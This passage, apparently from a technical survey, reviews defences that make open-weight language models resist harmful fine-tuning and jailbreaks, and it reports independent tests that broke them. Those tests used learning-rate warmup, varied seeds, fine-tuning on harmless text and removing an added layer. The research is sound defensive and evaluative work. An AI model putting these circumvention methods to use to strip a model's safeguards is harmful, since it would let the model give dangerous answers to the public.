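Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is the best-known defence of this kind. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start by giving the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning. RR can serve as this safeguard, so a developer can use TAR on top of prompt hardening. TAR then reinforces the safeguard in a loop:

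1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy for several steps, as an attacker would, to get new weights θ′.
2. Measure a tamper-resistance loss L_TR at θ′, which is low if the simulated attack has failed.
3. Repeat this with other simulated attacks, average the gradients of L_TR, and update the original weights:

θ ← θ − η [ λ₁ · mean ∇L_TR(θ′) + λ₂ · ∇L_retain(θ) ]

L_retain keeps the model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were. TAR computes the gradient of L_TR at θ′ but applies it to θ, as if the attack had added a fixed amount to the weights. Differentiating through every step of the attack would take far more compute.

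Each simulated attack is a short training run, which makes TAR much more expensive than RR with LAT, whose adversary only perturbs activations.

The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues simply rewarded the model for a high attacker's loss, it learned to raise that loss sharply in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. To restrict harmful knowledge, they therefore trained the model to spread its next-token probabilities as evenly as possible after an attack, which eventually stopped the simulated attacker at every step. To preserve refusals, they used a loss that compares the probability of a refusal with that of a harmful answer.

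The training still covers only the attacks it simulates. In the earlier toy example, each fine-tuning step of size 1 lowers the refusal score by about 5. If TAR simulated ten such steps, it could meet its objective by raising the score to 50, and the attacker's eleventh step would make the score negative. A real network can also resist in other ways, such as by disrupting the attacker's first steps.

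Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR resists hundreds of fine-tuning steps in tests with up to 26 attacks. They exclude prompt jailbreaks from their threat model, so TAR aims to protect only against fine-tuning attackers.

### Re-testing the claims

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested the TAR and RepNoise models that the methods' developers had released. For TAR, they used the version that suppresses biology knowledge. RepNoise makes activations on harmful text resemble noise. Its developers had reported that their version of Llama 2 still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

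Qi and colleagues' simplest change was to shuffle the training examples and run each attack five times. The original RepNoise code used a fixed order, so each attack always gave the same result. The published results fell within the range of the new ones, so they were reproducible, but they were far from the worst case.

| Change to the test | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs with different random seeds | RepNoise | At two of three learning rates, the worst run was about as harmful as for undefended Llama 2 |
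| Five runs with different random seeds | TAR | The best run exceeded 60% on WMDP-Bio for all three attacks; the published results were about 45% for one and near chance for two |
| Slower start and a decaying learning rate | TAR | The attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples | RepNoise | The model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions |
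| Fine-tuning on text the model was meant to retain | TAR | The model largely regained its accuracy on WMDP-Bio |
| Chat format and written answers, with no attack | TAR, first release | Accuracy was above 45% instead of about 25% |

Before TAR, the model scored about 70% on WMDP-Bio, so a score of 60% means the attack recovered more than three quarters of the accuracy the model had lost.

TAR seems to have resisted fine-tuning attacks partly because the attacker's training was unstable. In the original attacks, the gradients were very large during the first few steps, and the attacker's loss spiked. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model. They therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps instead of 30, and lowered it later. The spike largely disappeared and the attack succeeded reliably. This is a standard way to stabilise training,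 so an attacker could try it without special knowledge of TAR.

The attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps with 32 or 64 passages per step, long enough that training on hazardous biology could have retaught the model some of the subject. Training on text from the set that TAR was meant to preserve also succeeded, and since that text shouldn't teach hazardous biology, this is better evidence that the knowledge had remained in the model. So is the chat-format result, which involved no training. A later TAR release no longer had the chat-format weakness, but it became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

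TAR may still slow an attack. When Che and colleagues ran fine-tuning attacks of at most about 50 steps, TAR kept much more biology knowledge suppressed than RR did. But instability in the first steps affects short attacks most, so these results may overstate how well TAR protects against an attacker who stabilises those steps.

The published average also obscured a known weakness. Tamirisa and colleagues had found that LoRA largely broke TAR, but Qi and colleagues counted 28 attacks, apparently in an earlier version of the TAR paper, and only 2 used LoRA. Twenty fine-tuned the model on the same biology dataset with different settings, and adding variants of an attack that fails improves the average without making the model safer.

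Qi and colleagues allow that a defence can be useful without stopping every attack. They compare it to a safe certified to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could make a similarly limited claim about resistance to fine-tuning if it specified the attacker's tools and budget and testers searched thoroughly for attacks within those limits.

### Weak and strong attacks on retrained defences

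Hossain and colleagues trained seven defences themselves, including TAR, Booster and CRL, the jailbreak defence that extends RR. They applied each defence to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the original papers' default settings. They then attacked the 21 resulting models with the same search over settings as before.

Booster is a cheaper relative of TAR that simulates a single harmful step. Write H(θ) for the loss on harmful answers. During safety training, Booster adds the penalty

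λ [ H(θ) − H(θ − α∇H(θ) / ‖∇H(θ)‖) ]

The part in brackets is how much a step of length α would reduce the harmful loss. Keeping it small makes the attacker's first step less effective, but doesn't directly limit the effect of hundreds of steps.

Under malicious attacks, Booster, CRL and two other defences had average StrongREJECT scores within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A defence built against harmful fine-tuning therefore did about as badly as one built against jailbreaks. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Two more defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from between 0.38 and 0.46 to below 0.10, yet their average StrongREJECT scores after the attacks were still at least 0.70.

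The TAR model released by its developers resisted better, but it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. That is a large loss in capability for a defence that still failed on most harmful requests.

Testing a defence at its default settings might underrate it, and several of these defences were meant for weaker attackers. Hossain and colleagues therefore tuned Booster and a second implementation of TAR against a LoRA attack limited to 64 steps and a dataset with 2% harmful examples. They first searched for the version of this weak attack that most damaged the undefended model, then chose the defence settings that resisted it best. They then searched for new attack settings against each tuned defence, so that a defence couldn't succeed just by fitting one fixed attack.

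The tuned defences worked much better against the weak attack. Without a defence, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B both scored 0.56. Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 0.07, but Llama-3-8B still scored 0.41. With TAR, the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning also reduced the damage to general ability in five of six cases. For example, with Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the loss on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.14 to 0.08.

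Under the full-strength LoRA attack, however, every version, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82. Booster may therefore help a provider that filters customers' data and limits their training, but it offers little to the developer of an open-weight model. Hossain and colleagues tuned the defences only against the weak attack, so other settings might do better against the full-strength one, though they would probably also reduce capability more.

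### Whether training against weight changes also helps against prompts

The algebra that links activation changes to weight changes also works in reverse. Suppose that a jailbreak shifts the activation entering a layer from h to h + δ. The layer's output then changes by Wδ. The weight change

ΔW = Wδhᵀ / ‖h‖²

has the same effect on that activation, because ΔW·h = Wδ. Its size is ‖Wδ‖ / ‖h‖. If the model refuses a request under every weight change up to size ρ, it must therefore also refuse under any shift for which ‖Wδ‖ is at most ρ‖h‖.

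In the toy example, the worst jailbreak lowers the refusal score by 2, and h has a length of 2.24. A weight change of length 2 / 2.24 = 0.89 would lower the score by the same amount. A model trained to withstand every weight change of that length would therefore also resist the jailbreak.

In practice the guarantee is weaker. Most defences train against a weight change that does damage on average over many requests, while a jailbreaker can choose a different shift in activations for each request. A real prompt also changes the activations at many tokens and layers at once. Protection against weight changes may plausibly carry over to prompts to some extent, but this has to be tested.

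Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply this kind of training to unlearning. They found that fine-tuning on as few as 20 to 60 examples of the forgotten material could reverse one common unlearning method. Their remedy is sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique that other researchers had developed to help models generalise. Let F(θ) be the loss that is low when the model has forgotten the material. The objective is

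min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of F(θ + δ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

For small ρ, the most damaging weight change points along the gradient, δ = ρ∇F(θ) / ‖∇F(θ)‖. Substituting it gives, approximately,

F(θ) + ρ‖∇F(θ)‖ + λ · L_retain(θ)

The extra term penalises a steep slope with respect to the weights, which ordinary prompt hardening does not constrain. However, the approximation is accurate only near θ, and a long fine-tuning attack can move the weights too far from θ for it to hold.

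Fan and colleagues report that sharpness-aware minimisation and related smoothing methods make unlearned models more resistant both to relearning and to jailbreaks, which here means prompts that bring back unlearned knowledge. The result supports the view that training against weight changes can also make unlearned knowledge harder to recover through prompts, but it doesn't show that a chat model trained this way would be better at refusing harmful requests.

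*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025) trains chat models directly to refuse harmful prompts. It replaces TAR's simulated training runs with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes the model's activations on a harmful prompt as input and produces a LoRA patch intended to make the model comply. Training alternates between teaching the hypernetwork to produce more damaging patches and teaching the model to prefer the safe answer while a patch is in place. A separate loss, computed without the patch, preserves the model's usefulness.

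The hypernetwork generates a new weight patch for each prompt, so it resembles a jailbreaker more closely than a fine-tuner does. AntiDote therefore has a better chance of protecting against jailbreak prompts than a defence trained against one weight change shared across all prompts.

Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote against 52 attacks, including jailbreak prompts and changes to activations and weights. It had a low rate of harmful output under most of them, including role-playing prompts and adversarial suffixes. Booster and TAR did slightly better against prompts that use hypothetical framing or bury the request among harmless instructions. The researchers say that such prompts fool the hypernetwork because the activations look benign. This explanation is puzzling because the hypernetwork serves as the attacker during training and isn't part of the finished model.

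The comparison shows that a defence trained against weight changes can also resist many prompts, but it doesn't include RR or LAT. AntiDote also trains on pairs of safe and harmful answers, which could improve refusals even without an adversary. Comparing AntiDote with a model trained on the same pairs with the patches switched off would isolate the effect of the weight attacks.

AntiDote's resistance to fine-tuning also needs testing against stronger attacks. After fine-tuning on data with 20% harmful examples, the harmful-output rate on Llama-3.1-8B was 38.1% for the ordinary baseline, 28.5% for TAR, 8.8% for Booster and 5.9% for AntiDote. But Booster made almost no difference on similar models under the stronger attacks of Hossain and colleagues, so AntiDote's small lead over Booster is little evidence of how it would fare under those attacks.

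Training against weight changes can also weaken refusals outside the area it is meant to protect. Qi and colleagues found that the TAR model trained to withhold biology knowledge answered some harmful questions that the original model would have refused.

### Blocking the attacker's gradient

Some of the newest work keeps simulating attacks and tries to scale them up, as in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). A method from August 2026 instead tries to stop harmful examples from changing the weights at all. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, insert a fixed layer after the model's last Transformer layer. For an activation h, it outputs

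O(h) = (hᵀWh) · h

The layer only rescales h, and an "inverse adapter" then undoes the rescaling, so the model's answers stay the same. The researchers choose W so that Wh is close to zero for a set of harmful examples. Every term in the layer's gradient contains Wh, so little of the training signal from those examples should pass back through the layer.

The adapter complicates this argument. Where it exactly reverses the layer, the two together leave h unchanged and, by the chain rule, the gradient as well. The blocking in the experiments must therefore come from an explicit gate that Huang and colleagues add, which sets the gradient to zero whenever ‖Wh‖ / ‖h‖ falls below a threshold.

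An attacker with full control of the model could delete both the layer and its adapter, which would restore the original model without any retraining. An attacker could also leave out the gate, because the attacker's software, not the weights file, determines how gradients are computed. Huang and colleagues exclude such attacks by assuming that the developer has protected the added component, for example by encrypting it or fusing it with neighbouring computations.

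Fusion trains a single block to imitate both the adapter and the Transformer block after it, but the paper describes this only as a preliminary feasibility check. In the main experiments, the added layer comes after the last Transformer block, so there is no later block to fuse it with. The method therefore suits a partly protected release better than an ordinary open-weight one.

Under those assumptions, harmful fine-tuning had no measurable effect in any of six settings. On Llama-3.1-8B with one dataset, the attack success rate stayed at 3.5% with the defence and rose from 3.5% to 78% without it. But the developers already had all of the attacker's training examples and had set the threshold high enough to block every one. Since no example produced a gradient, the attack could hardly have changed the model. On the hardest dataset, the gate also blocked 21% of harmless examples for Qwen3-14B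 and 31% for Llama-3.1-8B, which would hinder legitimate fine-tuning.

The gate can fail even if nobody removes it. When Huang and colleagues continued training Qwen3-14B at a high learning rate on harmless data unlike the calibration set, the share of harmful examples the gate blocked fell from 100% to zero. An attacker might therefore train on harmless text first and then on harmful examples.

The method isn't designed to resist jailbreaks either. Because the adapter preserves the model's output, a jailbreak prompt that worked on the original model should still work. All of these results come from the method's developers, who did not test the most obvious attack, removing the component. An independent evaluation would need to test that first.
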